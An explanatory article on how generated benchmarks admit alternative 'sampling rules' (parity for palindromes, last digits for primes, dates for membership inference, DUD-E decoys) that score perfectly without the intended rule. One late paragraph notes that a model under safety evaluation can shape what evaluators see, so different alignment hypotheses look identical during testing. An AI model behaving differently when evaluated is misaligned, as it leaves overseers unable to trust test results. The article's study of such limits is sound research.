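# Language models that recover how a test dataset was sampled instead of the rule it was meant to test

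## How a generated benchmark can contain two correct rules

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers, used to measure what a machine-learning system can do. Many benchmarks ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime, whether brackets balance, or whether a string of bits reads the same in both directions. A script can generate thousands of these questions, but its author has to choose how to sample the "yes" and "no" cases, and that choice can leave a statistical pattern that predicts the answer by itself. A language model that writes and tests programs can find this pattern, return a program based on it, and score 100% without using the rule the designers intended.

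Made-up tasks are useful because their designers know the right answer to every question. For this reason, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) built *MLRegTest*, a collection of test data for 1,800 artificial yes/no tasks on strings of letters. They reason that if a system does well on data from a known process, one can trust it somewhat more on data from an unknown one.

### Making the dataset

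Benchmark designers start with a target rule, the rule they mean to test, such as "the string is a palindrome" (it reads the same forwards and backwards). They then write a generator, a procedure that draws examples and labels them. Examples whose correct label is yes are called positives, and the rest are negatives. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) gives a recipe that suits many tasks. Its generator picks yes or no with equal probability for each example, then draws a string to match. The only task-specific code it needs is a function that draws a positive of a permitted length and another that checks whether a given string is positive.

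Without a balance of palindromes and non-palindromes, a high score would mean little. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, but only 2⁵⁰ are palindromes, because the first fifty bits determine the other fifty. A generator that picked strings uniformly at random would produce a palindrome about once in 10¹⁵ draws, so a program that always answered "no" would get a nearly perfect score.

The designers then split the examples into three sets. A system learns from the training set, the designers use the validation set to choose among candidate versions, and the test set provides the published score. For each task, van der Poel and colleagues drew 100,000 strings per set and kept every test string out of the other two sets. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that write programs, used far fewer examples, with 100 for training, 100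 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

Even the way positives are sampled can introduce a second rule that works almost as well as the intended one. One task in MLRegTest asks whether a string over an alphabet of 64 letters contains the pair *aa*. The obvious way to generate a positive is to pick letters one at a time, all equally likely, while ensuring that *aa* appears somewhere. The chance of the pair appearing at any given place is only 1 in 4,096, so nearly every string reaches its last two places without one, and the generator has to put it there. In strings of 20 letters, about 98% of positives would end in *aa*, and a program that checked only the last two letters would score about 99%. Van der Poel and colleagues noticed this clustering at the end of the strings and reweighted the letter choices so that every positive of a given length was equally likely.

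Negatives need even more thought. Random strings are easy to generate, but for many rules they are far too easy to reject. With the 100-bit palindromes, a program that compared only the ten outermost pairs of bits and ignored the other forty would accept every palindrome and wrongly accept just one random string in 1,024. *MLRegTest* and the recipe of Butoi and colleagues both try to provide harder negatives. So does *Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures* (2020), which tests systems that write regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) and describes randomly sampled negatives as typically "obviously wrong".

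The usual remedy is the near-miss negative, which the generator makes by changing a positive slightly. Butoi and colleagues produce half their negatives this way. They insert, replace or delete symbols at random, with each further edit half as likely as the one before. Then they run the membership check, because an edited string can still be a positive. The regular-expression benchmark alters one part of the correct expression instead of editing a string, then draws a string that fits the altered expression. Singhal and colleagues make near-miss negatives for their palindrome task by flipping one bit in the first half of a palindrome.

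Near-miss negatives, which are a single edit away from a positive string, help catch weak learners. Van der Poel and colleagues trained 21,600 neural networks on randomly drawn strings. The networks averaged 94.4% accuracy on random test strings of the same lengths, and 78.1% when each positive test string was paired with a near-miss negative. However, an edit is itself a regular operation, and if it always changes a string in the same way, every near-miss negative in the dataset will have that change.

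### Two rules on the same strings

In a toy example, the target rule is that the brackets balance, meaning every opening bracket has its own closing bracket later in the string and none are left over. The generator works with strings of four brackets. It draws positives from the two strings that balance and makes each negative by reversing one bracket in a positive.

| String | Origin | Do the brackets balance? | Two of each bracket? |
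|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | positive | yes | yes |
| `()()` | positive | yes | yes |
| `()))` | `(())` with the second bracket turned | no | no |
| `()((` | `()()` with the last bracket turned | no | no |
| `((()` | `()()` with the second bracket turned | no | no |

Reversing one bracket always leaves three of one kind and one of the other, so a program that only counts brackets will label every example correctly. This follows from the construction and needs no experiment. Counting is a sampling rule here, meaning a rule that differs from the target and predicts the labels only because of how the generator drew the examples.

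A rule that checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets accepts the string `)(()`, but a rule that checks whether the brackets balance rejects it. The generator's support, the set of strings it can produce, contains eight of the sixteen possible four-bracket strings and excludes this one. The two rules disagree on four of the eight excluded strings.

Held-out accuracy, the usual measure of success, is the share of fresh examples from the same generator that a rule labels correctly. Counting and the target rule both score 100%, so by this measure the dataset contains two correct rules.

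Researchers have an older and looser term for such problems, "spurious correlations", which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes as features that help in the training data but are unreliable in general. A sampling rule is hard to detect because it holds in the validation and test sets as well as the training set, since one generator produced all three. Even an imperfect sampling rule can do harm. The rule about the last two letters would have been wrong on about one string in a hundred, and few people would question a score of 99%.

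### Incomplete facts and accidents

Every balanced string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, so the sampling rule states a true but incomplete fact about the target. Counting brackets is enough on this benchmark because the generator never draws an unbalanced string with equal counts. Among all strings with *m* brackets of each sort, the share that balance is 1/(*m* + 1), which falls from one in three for strings of four brackets to one in 51 for strings of a hundred.

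Other sampling rules have no connection with the target. Membership inference, for example, means telling whether a given text was in a language model's training data. Some designers build tests of it from a source that keeps growing, such as Wikipedia, taking positives from before a cut-off date and negatives from after it. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) points out that one can then sort the texts without consulting the model, by checking whether each dates from before or after 2023. The difference in dates comes only from how the texts were collected. Being old does not put a text in a training set, and many old texts are in none.

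*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a closely related distinction for language tasks, using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if a feature of it were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks both the feature and a given label would produce that label. A director's name in a film review is low on both measures, since replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity, because removing it from a sentence that contradicts another usually removes the contradiction. Its probability of sufficiency is low, because many sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything. The same is true of the bracket count when examples outside the generator's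 support are considered.

A good program should ignore an accident, and a designer can try to remove it from the data. Neither is possible with an incomplete fact. Any correct bracket checker will reject strings with unequal counts, just as even a human reader has to take account of the "not" in the example of Joshi and colleagues. The dataset lacks negatives such as `)(()`, for which the fact holds but the target rule does not.

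### Parity, XOR and rules written as code

For strings of bits, one very simple fact about a count is parity: whether the number of ones is even or odd. The string 110100 has three ones, so its parity is odd, which programmers write as 1 (and even as 0). The same answer comes from XOR, short for "exclusive or", an operation on two bits that gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Chained along the string it gives

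1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 1.

An XOR rule adds a chosen subset of a string's bits modulo 2 and ignores the others. For example, if the rule uses the first, fourth and sixth bits, and these are 1, 1 and 0, the output is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 0. There are 64 XOR rules for six-bit strings, one for each subset of the bits, including the empty subset, whose output is always 0.

Flipping any single bit of a string changes its parity, and flipping a second bit changes it back. An XOR rule behaves the same way, but only for the bits in its subset. Someone who knows five bits of a random six-bit string still has only a 50% chance of guessing its parity, because the parity depends on the sixth bit too. This makes parity hard to learn for methods that add up many weak clues. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, saw 200 examples of 100-bit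 strings and then labelled new strings by parity with 49.9% accuracy, no better than random guessing. Parity can be computed in one line of code that counts the ones and keeps the remainder after division by two.

A program-writing model is a language model that reads labelled examples and writes code meant to reproduce the labels. The prompt that Singhal and colleagues used lists the training strings with their labels and asks for a concise Python function, `f(x)`, that captures the relationship, but it does not name the target rule. The model supplies up to five candidate programs. Separate software then discards duplicates, along with any program that fails to return a label for even one training or validation string, and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the validation set. The procedure gets information about the target rule only from the labels, so if a sampling rule produces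 the same labels, the selection step has no basis for choosing between the two rules.

A function of this kind is more useful than a list of answers. Anyone can run it on any input the code accepts, inside or outside the support, provided the run ends (a time limit handles programs that never stop). Singhal and colleagues, for example, gave the model 200 examples of 10-bit strings and ran the resulting programs on strings of up to 100 bits. Running a program is also faster than asking a model for each answer. GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model, took about 54 seconds to label each test string directly, while a program from their procedure took about a fifth of a second. People can also read the code, though it shows only what the function computes, not why the model chose it.

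Here, a model understands a target rule if its answers agree with the rule across the whole domain the designers intended, for reasons that do not depend on the generator. The bracket counter fails both conditions. It is wrong about `)(()`, and it scored perfectly only because the generating script never flipped two brackets at once.

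## Why held-out accuracy cannot tell the two rules apart

In the palindrome task, let *f* be the target rule, "the string is a palindrome", and *g* the sampling rule, "the number of ones is even". The two rules agree on every 100-bit string from the generator of Singhal and colleagues, because the ones in an even-length palindrome come in pairs, and flipping a single bit to create a non-palindrome makes their number odd. On a test that uses only this generator, *f* and *g* therefore have the same accuracy, however many strings the test contains.

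### Two rules, one set of labels

Write *D* for the generator's probability distribution over strings. The error of a program *h* on *D* is the chance that it mislabels a random string from the generator:

err_D(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], where x comes from D.

Since *f* and *g* give the same label to every string in the support, both have zero error on *D*. Held-out accuracy estimates 1 − err_D(h), which is 100% for both.

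Collecting more examples from *D* does not help. Under Bayes' rule, each labelled example multiplies the odds on *f* against *g* by the probability of its label under *f* divided by its probability under *g*. This ratio is always 1, so even a million examples leave the odds unchanged. Data from *D* therefore cannot identify the rule, and any preference for *f* has to come from somewhere else, such as the learner's prior expectations.

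On another distribution, *D*′, the error of *g* is the probability that the two rules differ:

err_D′(g) = Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)], where x comes from D′.

The error of *g* on *D*′ can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how often *D*′ produces strings on which the two rules disagree. Suppose half the strings in *D*′ are palindromes and the other half are palindromes with two bits flipped in the first half. Flipping two bits keeps the number of ones even, so *g* accepts every string and is wrong on the 50% that are not palindromes.

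Changing the test distribution does not always expose the difference. Longer strings are a hard test for many rules, but parity separates palindromes from their one-flip negatives at every even length, so it would again score perfectly on longer strings generated the same way.

If the two rules differ on a small share of *D*, a big enough sample will separate them. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement, the sample size must be about 3 divided by that share. That is about 300 examples for a rule that is wrong on one string in a hundred, like the earlier rule about the last two letters, and about three million for a rule that is wrong on one string in a million.

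### What the guarantees cover

Singhal and colleagues give two mathematical guarantees for learning programs from examples. The first is for a search that tries programs in order of length and returns the first one that fits every training example. If some program of length *L* computes the labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ the returned program *h* satisfies

err_D(h) ≤ (L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)) / m.

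Here *m* is the number of independent training examples from *D*, and Σ is the alphabet of the programming language, which has |Σ| symbols. The length *L* is measured in those symbols, δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, and the logarithms are natural.

The proof is a counting argument. A program whose error exceeds ε has at most a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting all *m* examples, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |Σ|^L programs of length *L*, so the chance that any program with error above ε fits is at most |Σ|^L · e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives (L log|Σ| + log(1/δ))/m. The full formula includes an extra 2L² because the right length is not known in advance.

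None of these steps depends on what a program does outside the support. The proof covers every program that fits the sample, and each program's own length can replace *L*, so the shorter of two perfect programs has the lower error bound. For a list `x` of bits, the Python expression `x==x[::-1]` tests for a palindrome in ten characters, and `~sum(x)%2` tests for an even number of ones in nine. With an alphabet of 128 characters, 200 examples and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 28% for the palindrome test and 26% for the parity test. A search that tries shorter programs first would also find the parity test before the palindrome test.

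For longer programs, the bound gives no information at this sample size. Singhal and colleagues calculated it for short reference programs on three other tasks, with a much stricter δ of 10⁻¹⁰. With 200 examples, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% on all three. For the parity of ten chosen bits, with program length counted in characters, it rose to 46.7% with 1,000 examples and 99.5% with 100,000.

The other guarantee covers the selection step that Singhal and colleagues use with a program-writing model. Here *k* is the number of candidate programs and m_val the number of validation examples. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate's error on *D* is at most ε. If *k* is large enough that (1 − p)^k ≤ δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the selected program satisfies

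err_D(h) ≤ ε + 2√(log(4k/δ) / (2m_val)).

The ε allows for imperfect candidates, and the square-root term allows for chance in the validation set. That term has a factor of 2 because chance can make a bad program look better than it is and a good one look worse. With k = 5, δ = 0.05 and m_val = 100, log(4k/δ) is log 400, or about 5.99. Dividing by 200 gives 0.030, taking the square root gives 0.173, and doubling gives about 0.35 for the whole term.

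Even when one of the five candidates is perfect, the guarantee allows the selected program to mislabel up to 35% of strings from *D*. The guarantee also requires *p* to be at least 0.52, so the model has to write a good program more than half the time. Reducing the 35% to 1% would take about 120,000 validation examples.

A model that always wrote the parity program would satisfy the condition with p = 1 and ε = 0, because the condition concerns only errors on *D*, and parity makes none there.

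The 10,000 test examples provide much stronger evidence than either guarantee. A program with error *e* on *D* has a (1 − e)^10,000 chance of a perfect score, which falls below 5% once *e* exceeds about 0.03%. A perfect score therefore gives 95% confidence that the error on *D* is below about 0.03%, a limit more than a thousand times tighter than 35%. The parity program's true error on *D* is zero, but it misclassifies about half the strings in the balanced set with two-flip negatives.

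In the blog post *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era*, study co-author Galanti (2026) concludes that the method "recovers exact algorithmic rules from a handful of examples". Inferring an exact rule from perfect accuracy requires assuming that the model was unlikely to write any other program with the same labels on *D*. That assumption may be reasonable for some of the tasks, but on the palindrome task, a different program with the same labels can be written in one line of code.

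### The margin between rival programs

Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, study systems that infer a program from a few input-output examples, as a spreadsheet can fill a column after the user types the first few cells. They measure how firmly a set of examples separates two programs by their margin, the number of examples on which the programs' outputs differ. Examples on which the programs agree have no effect on the choice between them.

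Suppose the intended program returns the first word of a name and its rival returns the second. The example "Grace Hopper → Grace" fits the intended program, but changing the output to "Hopper" makes it fit the rival instead. If the intended program starts with no errors and the rival starts with *m* errors, the margin between them is *m*. After *k* such changes, the intended program has *k* errors and the rival has *m* − *k*, so they have the same number of errors when *k* is half of *m*.

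Si and Zhang tested this on 30 artificial tasks at each of three margins, choosing the most damaging corruption they could find. At a margin of one, one chosen corruption changed the result on all 30 tasks and cut accuracy on new inputs from 100% to zero, while random typos never changed the result. At margins of two and three, two corruptions always changed the result, but one never did. At a margin of two, one corruption leaves the programs tied, so the system's tie-breaking rule evidently favoured the intended one. On 20 tasks with a margin of one, the language models GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went from answering every question correctly to getting every one wrong after one corruption in the prompt.

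More examples usually help, because varied examples tend to widen the margin. On a public set of string-editing problems, two corrupted outputs changed the result on all 79 tasks when the system had three examples, but on none of 66 tasks when it had five. However, the margin between *f* and *g* on *D* is zero whether there are 200 examples or 10,000. Parity can therefore be selected even when no outputs are corrupted. The procedure of Singhal and colleagues replaces its current best program only when a new one makes fewer validation errors, so if the model writes both rules, the procedure keeps the one written first.

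A single correctly labeled two-flip negative would raise the margin to one and rule out parity. But with a margin of only one, mislabeling that example would make parity fit the data better than the intended rule.

### Underspecification and later work

Machine-learning researchers knew of the general problem before models wrote programs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first posted in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They identify underspecification as a key reason why models that pass their tests behave badly in use.

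Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues extended the argument to language models in *Position* (2024). They trained a small model on strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s, then gave it openings such as *abaa*, which never occur in such strings because an *a* follows a *b*. The model still made the numbers of *a*s and *b*s equal for 43.7% of these openings. Two other models, one trained with extra examples that encouraged this behaviour and the other with examples that discouraged it, reached the same minimal test loss (the usual measure of a language model's prediction error) but made the numbers equal at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to the model's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions over others. Similarly, if a program-writing model prefers the palindrome rule to parity, the test score neither causes nor reveals that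 preference.

Some researchers treat underspecification as extra uncertainty in the score. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between training runs to estimates of how often medical-imaging papers wrongly claim that one model beats another, so such a claim needs more evidence. This adjustment helps when underspecification makes scores vary, but *f* and *g* score identically on every sample from *D*.

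*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that more data of the same kind cannot remove the risk. In the palindrome task, suppose one team of designers means *f*, another means *g*, and both publish the same examples from *D*. A learner cannot tell the teams apart, so it returns the same program to both. On the balanced set with two-flip negatives, *f* and *g* give different answers on half the strings, and the program must be wrong for one team or the other on each of those. Its error rates for the two teams therefore add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more.

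Khanzadeh and colleagues also demonstrated the problem using images of coloured digits in which the ink's hue varied with the digit's size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels 26% of the time, the same rate at which hue-based labels differed from shape-based ones. The researchers propose querying the true system on inputs where the remaining candidates disagree, until no permitted query separates them. The surviving candidates are guaranteed to match the true system on permitted queries only if one of the original candidates was correct.

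Others have worked out what a learner can promise when it sees the new inputs but not their labels. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives a standard bound:

error on D′ ≤ error on D + λ + discrepancy.

Both extra terms depend on a chosen class of candidate rules. The term λ is the lowest combined error on *D* and *D*′ that any candidate achieves. The discrepancy is the largest increase, from *D* to *D*′, in how often the program disagrees with a candidate. If the candidates are *f* and *g* and the program is parity, the program's error on *D* is zero, and λ is zero because *f* is right on both distributions. The discrepancy is 50%, which is exactly parity's error on the two-flip set. The discrepancy can be estimated from unlabelled strings, but λ generally cannot, and neither term helps someone who looks only at *D*.

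A learner can also decline to answer. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) applies testable learning with distribution shift to neural networks. In this setting, the learner receives labelled examples from *D* and unlabelled inputs from *D*′. It must either reject the task or return a predictor with a proof that its error on *D*′ is nearly as low as possible. If *f* and *g* are both possible and *D*′ is the two-flip set, no predictor can have low error under both rules, so a sound learner would have to reject the task.

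*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety evaluations, where different hypotheses about a model's alignment can predict the same behaviour throughout the test but different behaviour elsewhere. In a safety evaluation, the model's own behaviour can also affect what the evaluators see, whereas the palindrome generator's support is fixed in advance.

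### Correct for the task as sampled

The parity program *g* is arguably correct for the task as sampled. The prompt never names the target rule, and parity labels every example in it correctly. For someone who only needs to label strings from this generator, parity is as good as the palindrome test.

But the benchmark's name and the conclusions people draw from it concern a wider task. Singhal and colleagues define the palindrome label for every string of *n* bits, including those their generator never produces. The program their method selected for 100-bit palindromes scored 100%, and they describe their perfect scores as evidence of "broad rule recovery". If agreement on *D* is enough to make *g* correct, a perfect score on *D* cannot also be evidence that the model found *f*. The parity program accepts 1100, which is not a palindrome, so it fails the wider task whether the mismatch is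 due to the benchmark's design or to the model.

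## The same fault in other datasets: primes, graphs, molecules and training-data detection

Parity fits every label in the palindrome data, but more often a generator leaves rules that fit only some of the labels, and a learner's score depends on how many of these rules it combines. This is easy to study in the prime-number tasks of Singhal and colleagues, because simple arithmetic gives the expected score of each partial rule.

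### Last digits and primes

In the simplest version of the task, the generator draws equal numbers of 100-digit primes and 100-digit composites (numbers that are not prime), with every number in a class equally likely. Every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, because a number with any other last digit is divisible by 2 or 5. About 60% of the composites end in one of the other six digits, so a program that checks only the last digit can accept every prime, reject about 60% of the composites and score about 80%.

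The last-digit rule is one of many true but incomplete facts about primes. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, so a program that checks both the last digit and the digit sum scores 87%. Also checking for divisibility by 7 raises the score to 89%. Singhal and colleagues found that a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, scored 88% to 90% on this version. A few divisibility rules would be enough for such a score, but we can't tell from the score which cues the network used.

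Singhal and colleagues also made a harder version in which the composites, like the primes, must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The table compares the two versions for programs that use trial division, rejecting a number if any prime up to a given limit divides it. The figures assume that the generator draws evenly from all the numbers each version allows.

| Primes the program checks | Accuracy with any last digit | Accuracy with restricted last digits |
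|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 80.1% | 50.0% |
| up to 5 | 86.8% | 66.9% |
| up to 7 | 88.7% | 71.7% |
| up to 13 | 90.6% | 76.3% |
| up to 29 | 92.3% | 80.6% |
| up to 97 | 94.2% | 85.3% |

With restricted last digits, transformer accuracy fell to about 57% to 60%. BLOOM-75M, a language model with about 75 million parameters, reached only 59.9% after 100,000 training examples. It would have scored 67% if it had learned just the digit-sum rule. That rule depends on all hundred digits, much as parity depends on every bit, and such rules are hard to learn through small adjustments to a network's weights.

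Even 60% is higher than expected if the last digits were the only leak. Once the last digits match between primes and composites, a handful of digits gives almost no information about whether a 100-digit number is prime, because the omitted digits can change its remainder on division by 3, 7 or any larger prime. Yet XGBoost, the decision-tree method that did no better than chance on parity, scored 61.8% on the restricted primes from only 200 examples. Singhal and colleagues attribute such scores to predictive local statistics but don't identify them. The most likely source is some remaining difference in how the generator drew primes and composites, such as an uneven mix of the four last digits among the composites. This is an inference from the scores, and only the generating code could confirm it.

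### From remainders to a primality test

The program-writing model, GPT-5-Thinking, scored 100% on the restricted version. *llm pv* (2026), a blog post about the study, describes one search, which used 100 examples of 100-digit numbers. The model began with simple digit rules, then tried remainders after dividing by 3, which gave 75%. A rule based on several remainders reached 98%. The model then wrote a Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for checking whether a large number is prime, which reached 100%.

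The 98% step is hard to explain by trial division alone. By Mertens' theorem, roughly 1.40/ln *P* of the numbers with the four permitted endings have no prime factor up to *P*. This share falls so slowly as *P* grows that a trial-division program would have to check every prime up to about a trillion to average 98% on fresh examples.

A rule can do much better on the examples used to choose it than on new ones. For example, a hundred large random numbers will mostly leave different remainders when divided by 10,007, so a program could list the remainders of the primes and reproduce nearly all the labels without any number theory. It would then fail on new numbers. The 98% was a training score and may partly reflect such fitting. It could still have been a useful clue for a model with prior knowledge of primes, and the Miller–Rabin program then had to pass a test on fresh data.

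To test whether an odd number *n* is prime, the Miller–Rabin algorithm writes *n* − 1 as 2^s · d, with *d* odd, and chooses a base *a*. If *n* is prime and does not divide *a*, then either a^d leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*, or one of the numbers a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d), …, a^(2^(s−1)·d) leaves remainder *n* − 1. A composite *n* fails this check for at least three quarters of the possible bases, so a program that tries several bases will almost never accept it as prime.

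The restricted task still has a rival rule that is practically impossible to detect. The Fermat test, a simpler test, accepts *n* if 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. In Python this is `pow(2,n-1,n)==1`. All odd primes pass, but so do a few composites, the smallest of which is 341 (11 × 31).

Such exceptions are extremely rare among large numbers. *The Probability that a Random Probable Prime is Composite* (Kim and Pomerance, 1989) proves that if a random odd number up to 10¹⁰⁰ passes Fermat's test with a random base, the chance that it is composite is less than 3 in 100 million. The Fermat program would almost certainly score 100% on a test set of 10,000 examples, even though it is wrong about 341. These exceptions can lie within the generator's support, unlike the strings that separate parity from the palindrome rule, but the generator draws them too rarely to matter.

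The validation set exposes errors in the cruder rules. A program that checks divisibility only by primes up to 29 should mislabel about 19 of the 100 validation examples, so the selection step will choose a real primality test if the model writes one. If all the candidates are partial rules, however, the selection step can only choose a partial rule.

### Is x + 47 prime?

This may be what happened on a variant in which the model is given a number *x* but the label indicates whether *x* + 47 is prime. The selected program scored 80.6%. Singhal and colleagues argue that adding 47 breaks many superficial correlations, and that the result suggests the model is often discovering "transferable computational structure" rather than merely memorizing patterns of primality.

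They also tried five differently worded prompts, which gave scores of 77.9%, 81.8%, 83.0%, 83.0% and 86.7%. A program that added 47 and ran a reliable primality test would score 100%, so none of these programs implemented the target rule, whatever structure they used.

How much arithmetic a program needs to score 80.6% depends on how the last digits of the negatives are distributed. For *x* + 47 to be a large prime, *x* must end in 0, 2, 4 or 6. If the generator drew the negatives with all last digits equally likely, checking for those four endings would score about 80% with no other arithmetic. Adding 47 would then have changed which last digits indicate a prime, but the last digit would still predict the label as well as before.

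Singhal and colleagues do not say whether they restricted the last digits in this variant. A fair restriction has to apply to *x* + 47 rather than *x*, because adding 47 to a number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 gives an even number. If they had restricted *x* to those endings in the negatives alone, every *x* in the positives would be even and every *x* in the negatives odd, and a rule that checks only the last digit would score 100%.

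The other methods' scores suggest that the digits were restricted. XGBoost scored 59.3%, and the small language models that Singhal and colleagues trained or fine-tuned scored between 51.7% and 60.3%. At least some of these methods would probably have found a rule that depends on a single digit and scores 80%, as the small transformer apparently did on the unrestricted primes. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables of data, scored 65.4%. That is close to the 65% that accepting every *x* ending in 6 or less would give if the digits were unrestricted.

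If the last digits were restricted, trial division of *x* + 47 by the primes up to 29 has an expected score of 80.6%, the same as the published figure. The match is weak evidence that the program works this way. Stopping at 23 gives 79.9% and going on to 31 gives 81.2%, so any score near 80% will be close to that of some trial-division rule. A program that used other cues could also get the same score.

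A model could write such a rule without knowing the number 47. When *x* + 47 is a large prime, *x* never leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, because *x* + 47 would then be divisible by 3. For the same reason, *x* never leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, 8 when divided by 11, or 5 when divided by 13. A model that can run code could tabulate the remainders of the positives and look for the ones that never occur.

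With about 50 positives in the training set, this would work well for small prime divisors. There is roughly an 80% chance that, for all four of these divisors, the forbidden remainder is the only one missing. For larger prime divisors, there are too few examples. On division by 29, four or five other remainders would typically be missing by chance, and a program that rejected those as well would wrongly reject some new primes.

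The four forbidden remainders also determine the offset up to a multiple of 3 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 3,003, and the smallest positive number that fits is 47. A solver could then test *x* + 47 for primality and get every label right. In this case the incomplete facts help a solver find the target rule, and the training data probably contained enough information to do so.

Singhal and colleagues' interpretation therefore has some support if they restricted the last digit, because even a partial trial-division rule for *x* + 47 uses arithmetic that applies to numbers of any length. If they did not, the last digit alone could explain nearly the whole score. Checking the selected program's code would settle the question, as would testing the program only on numbers *x* for which *x* + 47 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

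### A gap between two classes of graphs

A generator can also make a task easier by avoiding borderline cases. CycleCount, another task in the study, concerns cycles, or closed loops, in graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The generator leaves a gap between its two classes, so a program can separate them without an exact count.

A toy example shows how a gap allows several rules to fit. A connected graph with *v* points and *e* lines has *e* − *v* + 1 independent cycles, meaning loops that are not combinations of the others. Suppose every graph is connected and has 10 points, the negatives have at most 2 independent cycles, and the positives have at least 6. The negatives then have at most 11 lines and the positives at least 15.

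A program could score 100% by accepting graphs with more than 11, 12, 13 or 14 lines, because these rules differ only on graphs with 12 to 14 lines, and the generator never draws one. It could also score 100% by estimating the number of cycles and setting the threshold at 4, even if its estimates were off by 1.

Counting lines is another method that works only in some cases. Among connected graphs with the same number of points, more lines always mean more independent cycles. But a graph in separate pieces has one more independent cycle for each extra piece than a connected graph with the same numbers of points and lines. A program that only counts lines can therefore be wrong on graphs in separate pieces, and testing it only on connected graphs will never reveal the error.

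On CycleCount, the selected program scored 96.9%, or about 310 errors in 10,000, so it did not implement the target rule exactly even on the generator's own graphs. XGBoost scored 51.1% and the best fine-tuned model 65.7%, so the classes were not easy to tell apart from the raw encoding of the graphs. The program must have computed something more informative, but its score could come from either a flawed cycle count or a good proxy for one.

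### Dates that reveal the training data

People who collect their data instead of generating it with a script still choose where the positives and negatives come from. In membership inference, negatives (texts the model did not train on) are hard to identify because AI companies rarely publish their training sets. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) therefore selects texts by date. Its test set, WikiMIA, takes its positives from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its negatives from articles about events in 2023 or later, which older models could not have seen.

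*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* reports that, on eight published datasets, simple methods that never use the model beat the best tests of whether a text was in its training data. WikiMIA's labels are correct, but a simple method can guess most of them by searching each text for dates. At a setting that wrongly flags 5% of the texts outside the training data, this method found 94.7% of the texts in it, while the best published method that used the model found 43.2%.

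Beating a membership test in this way does not prove that the test itself relies on dates. But many such tests measure how well the model predicts a text, and a model may predict an old article well just because it trained on other articles about the same people and events. A new article full of unfamiliar names will be harder to predict. The test can then separate old articles from new ones without detecting membership, so high scores on these datasets are poor support for using it in copyright disputes or to check that a model has forgotten data.

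Methods for detecting training data lose much of their apparent success when the positives and negatives are collected in the same way. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, drew both from the same large text collection and found that most methods barely beat chance.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes and colleagues trained many models of their own on randomly chosen texts, so they knew which texts each model had been trained on, and a text's date could not predict whether it was one of them. Their strongest tests did detect training texts, but much less reliably than the early benchmarks had suggested. In practical settings, the chance of ranking a random training text above a random text the model had not been trained on stayed below 70%, where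 guessing gives 50%.

### Decoy molecules and missing proteins

In virtual drug screening, programs predict which molecules will bind to the protein a drug is meant to affect. Chemists publish many molecules that bind but far fewer that failed to bind when tested, so dataset designers add decoys, which are molecules they presume do not bind. The widely used DUD-E dataset, which Mysinger, Carchia and colleagues released in 2012, has 22,886 binding molecules for 102 proteins and about 50 decoys for each binding molecule.

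Its designers matched the decoys to the binding molecules on properties such as weight and electric charge, so that a program could not succeed by picking the heavier molecules. They also chose decoys whose structures were unlike those of the binding molecules, to reduce the risk that a decoy would bind.

The second precaution created a sampling rule. A program can accept molecules that resemble known binders and reject the rest, without considering the protein. This method has some basis in chemistry, since similar molecules often bind to the same protein, but it is incomplete because a small structural change can stop a molecule from binding. DUD-E's selection rule excludes molecules that resemble binders but don't bind. The decoys may also share features that come only from the selection procedure, and a program that recognized them by those features would be relying on an accident of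 the dataset.

Chen, Cruz and colleagues tested for this in *Hidden Bias in the DUD-E Dataset Leads to Misleading Performance of Deep Learning in Structure-Based Virtual Screening* (2019). They trained neural networks on three-dimensional images of molecules fitted into proteins, then trained others with the protein removed, as a partial-input baseline. The networks without the protein did about as well. Since binding depends on both the molecule and the protein, their scores could not have come from learning how the two fit together.

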